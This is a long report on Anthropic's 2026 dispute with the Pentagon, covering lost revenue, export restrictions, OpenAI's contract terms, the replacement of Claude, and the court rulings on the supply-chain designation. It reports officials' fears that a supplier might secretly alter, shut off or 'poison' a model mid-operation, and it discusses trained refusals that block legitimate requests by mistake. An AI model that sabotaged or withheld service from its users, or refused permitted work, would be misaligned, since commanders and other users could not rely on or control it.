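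Lost sales are particularly dangerous for Anthropic because it cannot cut its costs quickly. Financial Express puts its purchase commitments and leases at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Many customers pay only for what they use, but Fried reports that Anthropic owes minimum payments for computing regardless of how much it needs.

Anthropic buys computing from SpaceX and expects its payments to reach $3.1 billion a month. Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX, which calls its government relationships critical, could withdraw a large part of Anthropic's computing power within three months. So far SpaceX has had a commercial interest in continuing to supply Anthropic. The expected payments have more than doubled from $1.25 billion a month in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was already under way. One month at the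 new rate is worth more than 15 times the ceiling of Anthropic's Pentagon agreement.

### The June 2026 export restrictions

The Commerce Department buys little from Anthropic, but it controls exports of sensitive technology. In June 2026 the department imposed worldwide export restrictions on two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers to make sure it complied.

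The export rule also cut off customers in the United States. Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the software company Avantra, told ITPro that Anthropic had to block foreign nationals from the models, and that switching the models off for everyone was the only way to comply in time. Anthropic could not block only the people the order covered, probably because a customer's billing address does not show the nationality of the employees who use its account. Karstens said that teams that had planned for any model or supplier to disappear overnight barely noticed, while everyone else had to scramble.

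Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over a weekend to argue against the restrictions, according to Fortune (2026). The following Monday, the Pentagon announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models since the dispute began. It also said it would no longer depend on one AI provider. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in late June, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report that draws on Politico. Anthropic then restored the models.

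A rough calculation shows why this kind of power matters more than a contract. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter averaged about $127 million a day. If the shutdown had cut sales by a tenth for two weeks, the company would have lost about $178 million in revenue, nearly as much as the ceiling on its Pentagon contract. The one-tenth figure is an assumption, and the real loss may have been smaller because customers could switch to another Claude model.

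The order is weaker evidence that the government was punishing Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms. The timing looks suspicious because the two sides had been fighting for months. But David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Fortune that investors should have expected the government to intervene once companies built something powerful enough to scare people. If he is right, the government might have issued the order even if Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms. The Commerce Department also lifted its restrictions within weeks, while the Pentagon kept its designation and defended it in court, which suggests the two departments had different aims.

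### An illustrative model of the choice

A lab deciding whether to refuse military terms could set out the costs in a model like the one below. It is only an illustration, and nobody has reliable figures for most of it.

- Cost of refusing = lost direct revenue + lost sales through partners and customers + expected cost of other government action
- Cost of accepting = lost staff + lost customers + legal and reputational harm

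On money alone, the lab should refuse if the first total is smaller.

*Lost direct revenue* is the easiest term to estimate. The estimate requires data on actual payments, not contract ceilings, and for Anthropic the data must cover every federal agency, because Trump's order went beyond the Pentagon. The lost profit would be smaller than the lost revenue if the company could sell the freed computing capacity to someone else. Anthropic probably could, since demand for Claude has been growing fast.

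To estimate *lost sales through partners and customers*, Anthropic would need to compare how spending changed after the designation among customers with Pentagon contracts and similar customers without them. If only the first group cut its spending, the designation is the likely cause. A list of cancelled contracts would be less convincing, because customers also leave over price or for a competitor's better model.

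The *expected cost of other government action* is the size of the harm multiplied by how much refusing the Pentagon's terms changes its probability, since some actions would happen anyway. Newsbeast reports that Anthropic warned investors of investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government purchasing and visa decisions affecting its staff, and linked these risks to its public positions on AI. But the Federal Trade Commission's investigation covers the whole industry, according to Mint, including companies that accepted the terms, so it is hard to count as a cost of refusing.

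A small increase in the risk of losing revenue can matter more to a company's finances than a contract. Suppose refusal made the government 5 percentage points more likely to take some action that cost Anthropic a tenth of a year's revenue. At the third-quarter pace, a tenth is $6.8 billion, so the added expected loss would be $340 million, more than the Pentagon agreement could have paid over its full two years.

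Accepting military work also has drawbacks, including the possible loss of staff. Evidence of this would be people citing the work as their reason for resigning or rejecting a job offer. Fried reports that Anthropic had about $6.6 million in yearly revenue per employee, so $200 million corresponds to about 30 employees. A company does not normally lose that much revenue when one person leaves, though losing a few leading researchers could cost it much more. Still, the comparison shows how few resignations might cancel out the gain from a contract.

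*Lost customers* would show up as cancellations after a lab accepted military terms, ideally compared with sales at a lab that refused. *Legal and reputational harm* is the hardest term to estimate, because it depends on rare events such as a model contributing to an unlawful killing. A lab could go years without such an event and then face a claim larger than all it had earned from the military. Insurance might not cover the claim. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

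Direct revenue is therefore unlikely to decide the matter at a lab like Anthropic. It depends mainly on what the lab's managers believe about their own staff and about the government's willingness to retaliate. Managers have to judge both, and they can easily exaggerate either to justify a decision they already prefer.

Anthropic also has some freedom to choose the more expensive option. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its founders control 50.1 percent of the vote in most shareholder votes. Outside investors who wanted the military business back could not outvote the founders, though they could sell their shares.

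### Has the dispute cost Anthropic billions?

After suing the government in March 2026, Anthropic estimated that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in business. Anthropic had a reason to give a high figure, because a company that asks a court to suspend a government measure has to show serious harm. It was more cautious with investors, telling them that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions".

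Anthropic's total revenue kept growing after Trump's order. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Revenue more than doubled from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter (the half-year total minus the second-quarter figure) to $11.56 billion in the second, the first full quarter after the order. The number of customers who had spent at least $100,000 over twelve months rose from about 950 to more than 11,900 in a year.

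This doesn't refute the estimate, because the right comparison is with what Anthropic would have earned without the dispute. A loss of $2 billion would be about 6 percent of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026, and growth this fast could easily hide it. Figures on existing customers also leave out any company that was about to sign a contract but went to a competitor.

Growth slowed to 47 percent in the third quarter, which could be a delayed effect. thezvi attributes the slowdown to other causes, including stronger competition from OpenAI, several Claude models that users disliked and concerns about how long Anthropic keeps data from Fable. The June shutdown could also have contributed by making customers wary of relying on one supplier, but the revenue figures don't show how much each cause mattered.

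Anthropic's reported losses don't help answer this question either. It had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of the year, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge. Anthropic had raised money through instruments that convert into shares, and when the company's value rose, accounting rules required it to record the increase in their value as a loss.

Investors could weigh the dispute when Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, two months after the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 first proposed, and raised a record $81.3 billion. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported that Google and Microsoft, which both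 do business with the Pentagon, were among the companies that bought a further $26 billion of shares privately. Both were evidently willing to be seen backing Anthropic, though they also profit from selling it computing power.

Given Anthropic's listing, a crippling loss is very unlikely, but the share price varies too much to reveal a loss of a few billion dollars. At $83 a share, investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. At that ratio, permanently losing $2 billion a year in sales would reduce its value by about $44 billion, or 3 percent, while the shares moved by 17 percent on the first day alone. The Paypers reports that prospective buyers had cut their valuations from as much as $2 trillion in early October to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion in November, after a briefing on the company's finances and a fall in technology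 stocks.

Anthropic could also afford a long dispute. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, more than 600 times the maximum value of the agreement it lost. A smaller AI company with the same designation might have to give in before a court ruled on its case.

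## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon's terms on February 26, 2026. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models, and within hours OpenAI had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Replacing Claude took much longer, and the Pentagon did not announce that it had stopped using Anthropic's products until October.

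### From the January strategy to the March designation

The dispute began with Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy. Its "all lawful uses" term conflicted with Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, so the Pentagon had to reopen its agreement with a supplier it already relied on. Anthropic had been the first frontier lab to put models on the government's classified networks, and military staff were using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

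That month US forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. According to the German broadcaster DW, The Wall Street Journal reported that the forces had used Claude. Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon commented, and Claude's exact role is unclear. Anthropic's two limits, on fully autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans, would not have ruled out using Claude in a raid that soldiers planned and carried out. The report still made the negotiations harder, because it raised the question of whether Anthropic wanted a say in particular missions, which Amodei denied.

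By mid-February the Pentagon was threatening to punish Anthropic as well as end its contract. One anonymous source told Axios that senior defense officials had been frustrated with the company for some time and welcomed the chance for a public fight (*Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*, 2026). If accurate, this would explain why the Pentagon didn't simply let the agreement lapse and buy from someone else.

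The Pentagon gave Anthropic until Friday, February 27, to accept its terms. Amodei (2026) refused a day early in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* and made public the Pentagon's threats to remove Claude from its systems, designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and use the Defense Production Act to force the company to drop its safeguards. He called the last two threats contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. The Pentagon could reasonably reply that a supplier can be both essential and unreliable, and that a buyer has most reason to worry about an unreliable supplier when it cannot do without that supplier.

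Trump announced his order about an hour before the deadline, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Shortly after the deadline passed, Hegseth posted that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor, supplier or partner could conduct "any commercial activity" with it. He gave the Pentagon up to six months to move to another provider.

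Taken literally, Hegseth's post banned companies that do business with the military from working with Anthropic. That would have been disastrous for Anthropic, because its main cloud partners all do business with the military. Capital Brief reported that Anthropic said Hegseth had no authority to impose such a ban.

The formal designation was much narrower. Anthropic received the letter on March 4, and the Pentagon announced the next day that the company and its products were a supply-chain risk "effective immediately" (Michigan Public, *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the letter applied only when a customer used Claude as a direct part of a Pentagon contract.

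Amodei also apologized for the tone of the leaked memo. He said that he had written it within hours of Trump's order and that it did not reflect his considered views. He described recent talks with the Pentagon as productive. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering and chief technology officer, promptly denied this, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic CEO says Pentagon ban less harsh than Hegseth had threatened*. Anthropic sued a few days later.

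### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's best argument is that a supplier that can rule out a lawful use has a veto over decisions that the law gives to commanders. Voters elect the president and Congress, who decide when and how the country may use force, and nobody elected Anthropic. Several suppliers with different rules would make the problem worse, because a planner might have to check which company's policy allowed the task at hand.

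Amodei accepted much of this. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he presented the two limits as restrictions on broad kinds of use that left individual operations to the military. This distinction only partly answers the objection, because a company that bans a kind of use rules out every operation of that kind in advance.

Michael also argued that commanders need a dependable supplier. He said on the *All-In* podcast that he wanted a "reliable, steady partner" for work on autonomous systems and "someone who's not going to wig out in the middle" (quoted in Gairola, 2026). A commander who has built a plan around a tool cannot renegotiate its terms during a battle, so the terms should be settled before deployment. But Anthropic's two limits were already settled and in writing. A surprise is more likely to come from the refusals that developers train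 into a model, because a legitimate request can trigger them by mistake. Signing an "all lawful uses" term would not remove those refusals.

Michael's complaint about Claude's values is weaker. He told CNBC in March that Claude would "pollute" the supply chain because it had a "different policy preference" built in, according to The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*. He pointed to the constitution, Anthropic's written guide to how Claude should behave, and said soldiers could end up with ineffective weapons or body armor as a result. He was describing a possible harm rather than a known defect. Every frontier lab trains preferences into its models, and OpenAI has said it does not give the Pentagon versions without safety training. If trained values were enough to make a model a supply-chain risk, the Pentagon's replacements for Claude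 would be risks too.

Michael's argument about dependence is better. He recalled a "whoa moment" when defense leaders realized how indispensable Claude had become and what losing it would mean (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*). A sensible buyer would then look for other suppliers, even if it agreed with everything Anthropic said about weapons and surveillance. But it would not need to bar its contractors from using Claude.

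### Anthropic's case

Anthropic had separate reasons for its two limits. Its objection to fully autonomous weapons was technical and might not last. Amodei supported partly autonomous weapons such as those used in Ukraine, and thought fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defense. But he argued that current frontier models were not reliable enough to power them, and that using them this way would put American troops and civilians at risk. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, but he said the department had not accepted the offer.

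The Pentagon could reply that testing is its job. Its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires testing under realistic conditions, so an unreliable model should fail before it reaches the battlefield. But that depends on how good the testing is, and the Pentagon had halved its independent operational testing office the year before. Still, Anthropic was asking the Pentagon to trust the company's judgment of a weapon that did not yet exist. The two sides could instead have agreed on a test that the weapon would have to pass.

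Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance concerned what the law already allows. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Axios gave social media posts and concealed-carry permits as examples of what the Pentagon can already collect. A single location record reveals little, and combining millions of them by hand would take a huge number of analysts. Amodei argued that AI can assemble these records into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. "All lawful uses" would therefore include surveillance that is legal only because it was once impractical.

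This is the better of Anthropic's two arguments. Commanders have a strong interest in finding out whether a weapon works, but no one in the chain of command has a similar interest in protecting the privacy of Americans whose records the government may lawfully buy. The obvious objection is that Congress should fix the law. Amodei noted that the practice already faced opposition from both parties in Congress, which suggests that a new law was possible, but the government could keep buying the data until it passed.

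Officials told OpenAI that they considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. If so, Anthropic's limit would barely have restricted what the Pentagon did. Amodei said that, to his knowledge, neither limit had slowed the military's adoption of Claude. The Pentagon could answer that "mass surveillance" is vague, that Anthropic might stretch its meaning later, and that accepting one supplier's veto would encourage other suppliers to demand their own. The dispute was mostly about who could restrict lawful uses, rather than about any use the Pentagon had planned.

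### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI published extracts from its contract on February 28. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company claimed three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The first two closely resemble Anthropic's limits. OpenAI said its agreement had more safeguards than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

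But the contract also lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", the term Anthropic refused. The restrictions that follow vary greatly in strength.

| Part of the agreement | What it adds |
|---|---|
| The model may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Restates existing rules |
| The model may not make other high-stakes decisions that existing rules reserve for a person | Restates existing rules |
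| Autonomous systems must undergo the testing in Directive 3000.09 | Restates Pentagon policy, in its January 2023 version |
| Intelligence work must comply with the Fourth Amendment and surveillance law | Restates the law |
| Domestic law enforcement is off limits except where the law permits it | Restates the law |
| No deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data (added March 2) | Appears to bind the Pentagon beyond current law |
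| The Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, need a new agreement (affirmed March 2) | Limits who may use the system |
| OpenAI runs the model in the cloud, with its own filters and security-cleared staff | Relies on technical control |

OpenAI's clause on autonomous weapons is much weaker than the red line it is supposed to protect, because its ban on the model directing a weapon applies only where another rule already requires human control. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, concluded that, unlike Anthropic's terms, the published extract gave OpenAI no independent right to forbid a lawful use.

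OpenAI said the contract would hold the Pentagon to today's laws and policies even if the government later relaxed them. The published wording only partly supports this. It gives a date for Directive 3000.09, but the clause on human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. The Pentagon can rewrite its own policy without Congress, so that clause may not hold it to today's policy.

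The March 2 amendment gives OpenAI more. It bars "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, expressly including the use of commercially acquired personal information. Amodei had complained four days earlier that the law did not prohibit this use. If the Pentagon honors the amendment's plain meaning, it has given up something the law allows. But the amendment covers only intentional surveillance, so an official could argue that it doesn't cover records of Americans gathered during a search for foreigners. It also begins with the words "Consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer could cite to argue that it bars nothing the law permits.

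OpenAI relies heavily on technical control to make up for the weak wording. It keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, which includes classifiers that check how people use the model. Its security-cleared engineers and safety researchers also work with the government. OpenAI says these measures will let it verify that nobody crosses its red lines. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude Gov in this way.

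Running the model only in the cloud also makes autonomous weapons harder to build. OpenAI argued that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model on the device. That is true of a drone that has lost its radio link, but a weapon with a working connection could take instructions from a remote model. The cloud-only restriction therefore makes this use impractical in many battles, but not impossible.

The extracts also leave open what happens if OpenAI's filters block a lawful request. OpenAI could cite its discretion over the filters, and the Pentagon could cite the phrase "all lawful purposes". OpenAI can terminate the contract if the Pentagon breaks its terms, but after what happened to Anthropic, a supplier would hesitate to do that during a war.

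The Pentagon's acceptance of these controls weakens its case against Anthropic. The Pentagon had warned that Anthropic might interfere with an operation, yet it signed with OpenAI, which runs and updates live filters on its model. Under the published terms, OpenAI has more power to interrupt a military user than Anthropic had after Claude was on an air-gapped network. The Pentagon seems to have objected less to a supplier's technical power than to a supplier claiming in writing, and defending in public, a right to forbid lawful uses.

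Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, said that OpenAI and xAI had accepted the same "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected", according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. He said it combined references to existing law with agreed safety mechanisms. Anthropic cannot have rejected the final version of OpenAI's deal, though, because OpenAI negotiated the clause on purchased data after Anthropic's refusal. Altman later admitted that his company had rushed the announcement and it looked "opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk, and asked it to offer every lab the same terms.

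OpenAI has since described its position more simply and strongly, saying in its July 2026 principles that its Pentagon contracts allow "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The clause published in February was conditional, so unless OpenAI has renegotiated it, the principles overstate the contract's restrictions. OpenAI also said in July that it supported legislation on the highest-risk military uses, which would make its restrictions less dependent on one contract.

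### Google and the later agreements

The Pentagon wanted to avoid depending on a single AI supplier again. In May, Michael said it was irresponsible to rely on one partner, and the department made AI deals with Nvidia, SpaceX and others, according to Stocktwits' *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment’*. SpaceX's subsidiary xAI had already agreed to put Grok on classified systems.

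Google also moved from office work on GenAI.mil to classified networks. In June the Pentagon was testing models from Google, OpenAI and xAI as replacements for Claude, Tech Times reported in *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). By the end of August, the department was deploying Gemini and OpenAI's models across its classified networks, according to MeriTalk. Hegseth's January order also applied to Google's contracts, so the company's 2026 agreement presumably permits all lawful uses.

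To keep any restrictions, Google would need contract clauses like OpenAI's or technical control. Technical control would depend on where Gemini runs. Google could monitor use on its own cloud, as OpenAI does, but on an air-gapped network it could see no more than Anthropic could. Nvidia would have even less control, because it mainly sells chips and publishes models that customers run themselves.

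Each supplier has less bargaining power because the Pentagon has several. Google's managers know that if they objected to a use of the company's AI, the Pentagon could move the work to OpenAI or xAI.

### Removing Claude

The Pentagon could sign with OpenAI in a day, but replacing Anthropic's models would take longer. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products it was using in the Iran war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Defense One had estimated that finding and deploying a replacement could take three months or longer, as TechRepublic noted in *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*.

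The main difficulty in replacing Claude was the software built around it. Palantir's Maven system used many prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. A prompt that works well with one model can give worse answers with another, so engineers have to rewrite and retest it. Parts of the military that did not need Claude could act sooner. On March 20, a Marine Corps colonel said the Marines would not use Claude in Maven, according to Janes' *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*.

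Michael said in June that the department had completed about two-thirds of the transition. By September 10 he had confirmed that 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified AI workload had left Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). The two figures may not measure the same thing, but if they are roughly comparable, the first two-thirds took about three and a half months and the next quarter of the work took nearly three, as one would expect if the Pentagon had moved the easiest tasks first.

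The six months Hegseth had allowed for removing Anthropic's software ran out at the end of August, before the Pentagon had finished. MeriTalk gave September 29 as the deadline for the Pentagon and its contractors to remove all of it. In October, a department spokesperson said the Pentagon had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

Michael was less definite on November 20. When CNBC asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he replied, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities", and said it wasn't being used for the things Anthropic refused to do either. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces the exchange. He may have been speaking loosely, but his answer could allow for office work or research, which the October statement ruled out. All these figures and assurances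 come from the Pentagon, which wanted to show that it could manage without Anthropic.

In the same interview, Michael described Anthropic's restrictions much more broadly than Amodei had. He said that the company's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, and asked who was in the Pentagon's supply chain "besides weapons developers". The claim about battlefield management is hard to reconcile with the military's use of Claude in operational planning and inside Maven. The claim about weapons development may refer to Anthropic's general usage policy, which bans the design of weapons and applies to contractors that buy the ordinary version of Claude. A missile maker could reasonably find that ban a nuisance, but the Pentagon could have negotiated an exception to these commercial terms without demanding that Anthropic give up its two limits.

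### Who had the stronger bargaining position?

Anthropic was hardest to replace on the day it refused, because the United States was about to attack Iran and the Pentagon had no other model ready for much of the work. This gave Anthropic power over the Pentagon, but that power was very hard to use. Threatening to stop supporting Claude would have confirmed Michael's claim that Anthropic might quit in the middle of an operation, and made the designation much easier to defend in court. Anthropic instead offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost, with help from its engineers, for as long as the transition took. Amodei said he did not want to deprive troops of important tools during major combat.

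OpenAI's agreement weakened Anthropic's position immediately, even though the new models could not yet do Claude's work. The Pentagon now knew a replacement was coming, so officials only had to endure a slow transition. The labs might have obtained stronger terms if they had all held out, since OpenAI said several of them generally shared its red lines. But each had a reason to sign first, and xAI had already agreed to supply its model. OpenAI said it signed partly to calm the conflict and open a path for other labs, which may be true, but it also took over a rival's customer.

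Anthropic's refusal may have improved the terms for others. Within days of Amodei's statement, and after public criticism of the first version of OpenAI's contract, the Pentagon agreed to add the clause on purchased data to that contract. Neither company has shown that Anthropic's refusal caused the concession. If it did, Anthropic bore the consequences of a refusal that helped a competitor gain a protection.

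Anthropic's Mythos model gave it a different kind of bargaining power. Officials could replace Claude for summarizing documents or planning operations, but they evidently did not think they could ignore Mythos. The model is unusually good at finding and fixing weaknesses in software, which makes it useful for defending government networks and dangerous if an attacker has it. In May, Michael said that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk but called Mythos "a separate national security moment" that officials were dealing with across the government. MeriTalk reported that the government had continued to discuss working with Anthropic on the model.

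Mythos seems to have helped Anthropic more with the rest of the government than with the Pentagon. In early September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic" and added that the company had done what officials asked. Michael posted the next day that Anthropic was still designated a supply-chain risk, according to *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026). Curi also reported that Anthropic had given its co-founder Tom Brown a larger role in dealing with the White House after personality differences under Amodei's leadership made the conflict worse. Better relations may therefore explain Lutnick's remark just as well as Mythos does. Mythos was also not purely an advantage, since a version of it was one of two models the Commerce Department restricted in June.

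### How customers and investors reacted

Some defense technology companies dropped Claude after the designation, Capital Brief reported. Microsoft told Reuters that it would keep offering Claude through its office software, GitHub and its AI platform to every customer except the Pentagon, and that it could still work with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense. Microsoft thus read the designation narrowly. Its decision mattered more to Anthropic than the loss of several small contractors, because Anthropic depends so heavily on cloud providers.

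Investors were divided at first. 1789 Capital, a venture firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., abandoned an investment in Anthropic worth hundreds of millions of dollars because of the dispute, a small fraction of what Anthropic raised on the stock market in November. Elon Musk, whose xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, called Anthropic's leaders "principled" that week and said SpaceX was "extremely likely" to keep renting it computing power, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Calls Anthropic’s Models ‘Great Products,’ Jassy Says ‘We’re Big Believers’*. SpaceX's income from Anthropic gave Musk a financial reason to stay on good terms with the company.

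Michael gave his CNBC interview on the second day of trading. The shares were at about $87.63 before the market opened, 10 percent below the first day's close, after briefly touching $83.46. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, complained that it was "maybe not the day to be on CNBC". But Michael was repeating a position that Anthropic had already disclosed to investors and that the D.C. Circuit had upheld in September. The shares had also fallen 16 percent from their first-day peak before he spoke. Investors taking profits after a record listing could explain the whole decline.

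## How far can the government punish a supplier over its safety limits?

The Pentagon may stop buying from a company whose terms it dislikes, and neither side in Anthropic's lawsuits disputes that. The suits challenge the further penalties the government imposed. On August 27, 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for speaking out. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision to exclude the company from military work. Both rulings can stand because the Pentagon used two different statutes, though the judges drew opposite conclusions from much the same events.

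### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under both laws on March 3, 2026. Congress passed the older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it feared that a global technology industry had left the Pentagon's networks open to attack. The law lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national-security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command or weapons. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for applying it described the threat as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or other hostile elements.

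The newer law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition of a supply-chain risk does not require an adversary, and its list of harmful acts ends with "otherwise manipulate," which is broader than the older law's "otherwise subvert."

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | a person |
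| What they might do | sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Where a company can challenge it | Federal district court | The D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Unlawful (August 27) | Upheld (September 25) |

Congress assigned the D.C. Circuit to review actions under § 4713, so Anthropic (2026) petitioned that court directly on March 9. It sued in California the same day over the § 3252 designation, President Trump's order to federal agencies, and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with the company. The judges had few earlier cases to guide them. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, called the § 3252 designation unprecedented.

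### The California rulings

Judge Rita Lin, the first to rule, issued a preliminary injunction against all three measures on March 26. This is a temporary order that protects one side until the court decides the case. AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* quotes her warning that, under Hegseth's ban, a company that used Claude in a customer-service chatbot could not be a defense contractor. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, called the decision "a disgrace" and claimed it contained dozens of factual errors.

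Lin issued the final ruling in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in August. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same thing regardless of the speech.

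The government argued that statements connected to a contract negotiation were not protected speech. Lin rejected this, citing *Janus* (2018), in which the Supreme Court treated public-sector pay bargaining as a matter of great public concern. She reasoned that Anthropic was discussing how the government should use a powerful technology, which is still a matter of public concern when a contract is also at stake. The government did not dispute that its measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking.

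Lin relied heavily on the government's own words to assess its motive. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael complained in a four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Nothing in the record mentioned a supply-chain risk before the dispute became public.

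The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin rejected this for two reasons. First, Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a high-level security clearance. Second, the government had told the court it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, so in her view signing would not have spared the company. The second reason is weaker, because a buyer can reasonably trust a supplier more after it agrees to the buyer's terms, even if the supplier could still alter the model.

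Her best evidence is an email that Michael sent to Amodei on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation. Michael wrote of the draft contract, "I think we are very close here." An official who believed that Anthropic might sabotage military systems would be very unlikely to be close to signing a new contract with it. The government could say that a deal would have restored its trust, but that would make the designation a way to pressure Anthropic in a negotiation, which § 3252 does not allow.

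Lin also found that the designation violated § 3252, which she read as covering covert acts such as hidden malicious code, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. In March she had used the phrase "Orwellian notion" to describe branding an American company a potential adversary in this way (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting*, 2026).

The Pentagon had skipped required steps too. The secretary must consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but his letters to six committees contained no such discussion. The Pentagon's rules require a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.

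The government's account of the danger also changed. On March 17 Michael swore that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates, and by the summer the government said it feared that Anthropic would "poison" a future model. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, which left distrust of Anthropic as the only reason for singling the company out.

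The government made a better argument about subcontractors. It said that ordinary purchasing powers would not keep Claude out of products that other companies sold to the Pentagon. Lin answered that Michael's memo had not mentioned this problem and that existing rules appeared to cover it. But the main rule she cited exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include the ordinary version of Claude. The existing rules may therefore have left a gap, even if the Pentagon did not give that reason at the time.

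### What the California relief requires

Lin concluded that Anthropic was entitled to have the § 3252 designation cancelled and to a permanent injunction, with the details to follow in a separate order. She refused the government's request to delay the injunction for seven days. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had done nothing or had taken only interim steps.

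The relief does not entitle Anthropic to military business. The Pentagon can still lawfully choose another vendor, as MeriTalk reported, and may end its contracts with Anthropic if it follows the usual rules. Moving military work from Claude to Gemini or OpenAI's models therefore violated neither of Lin's rulings.

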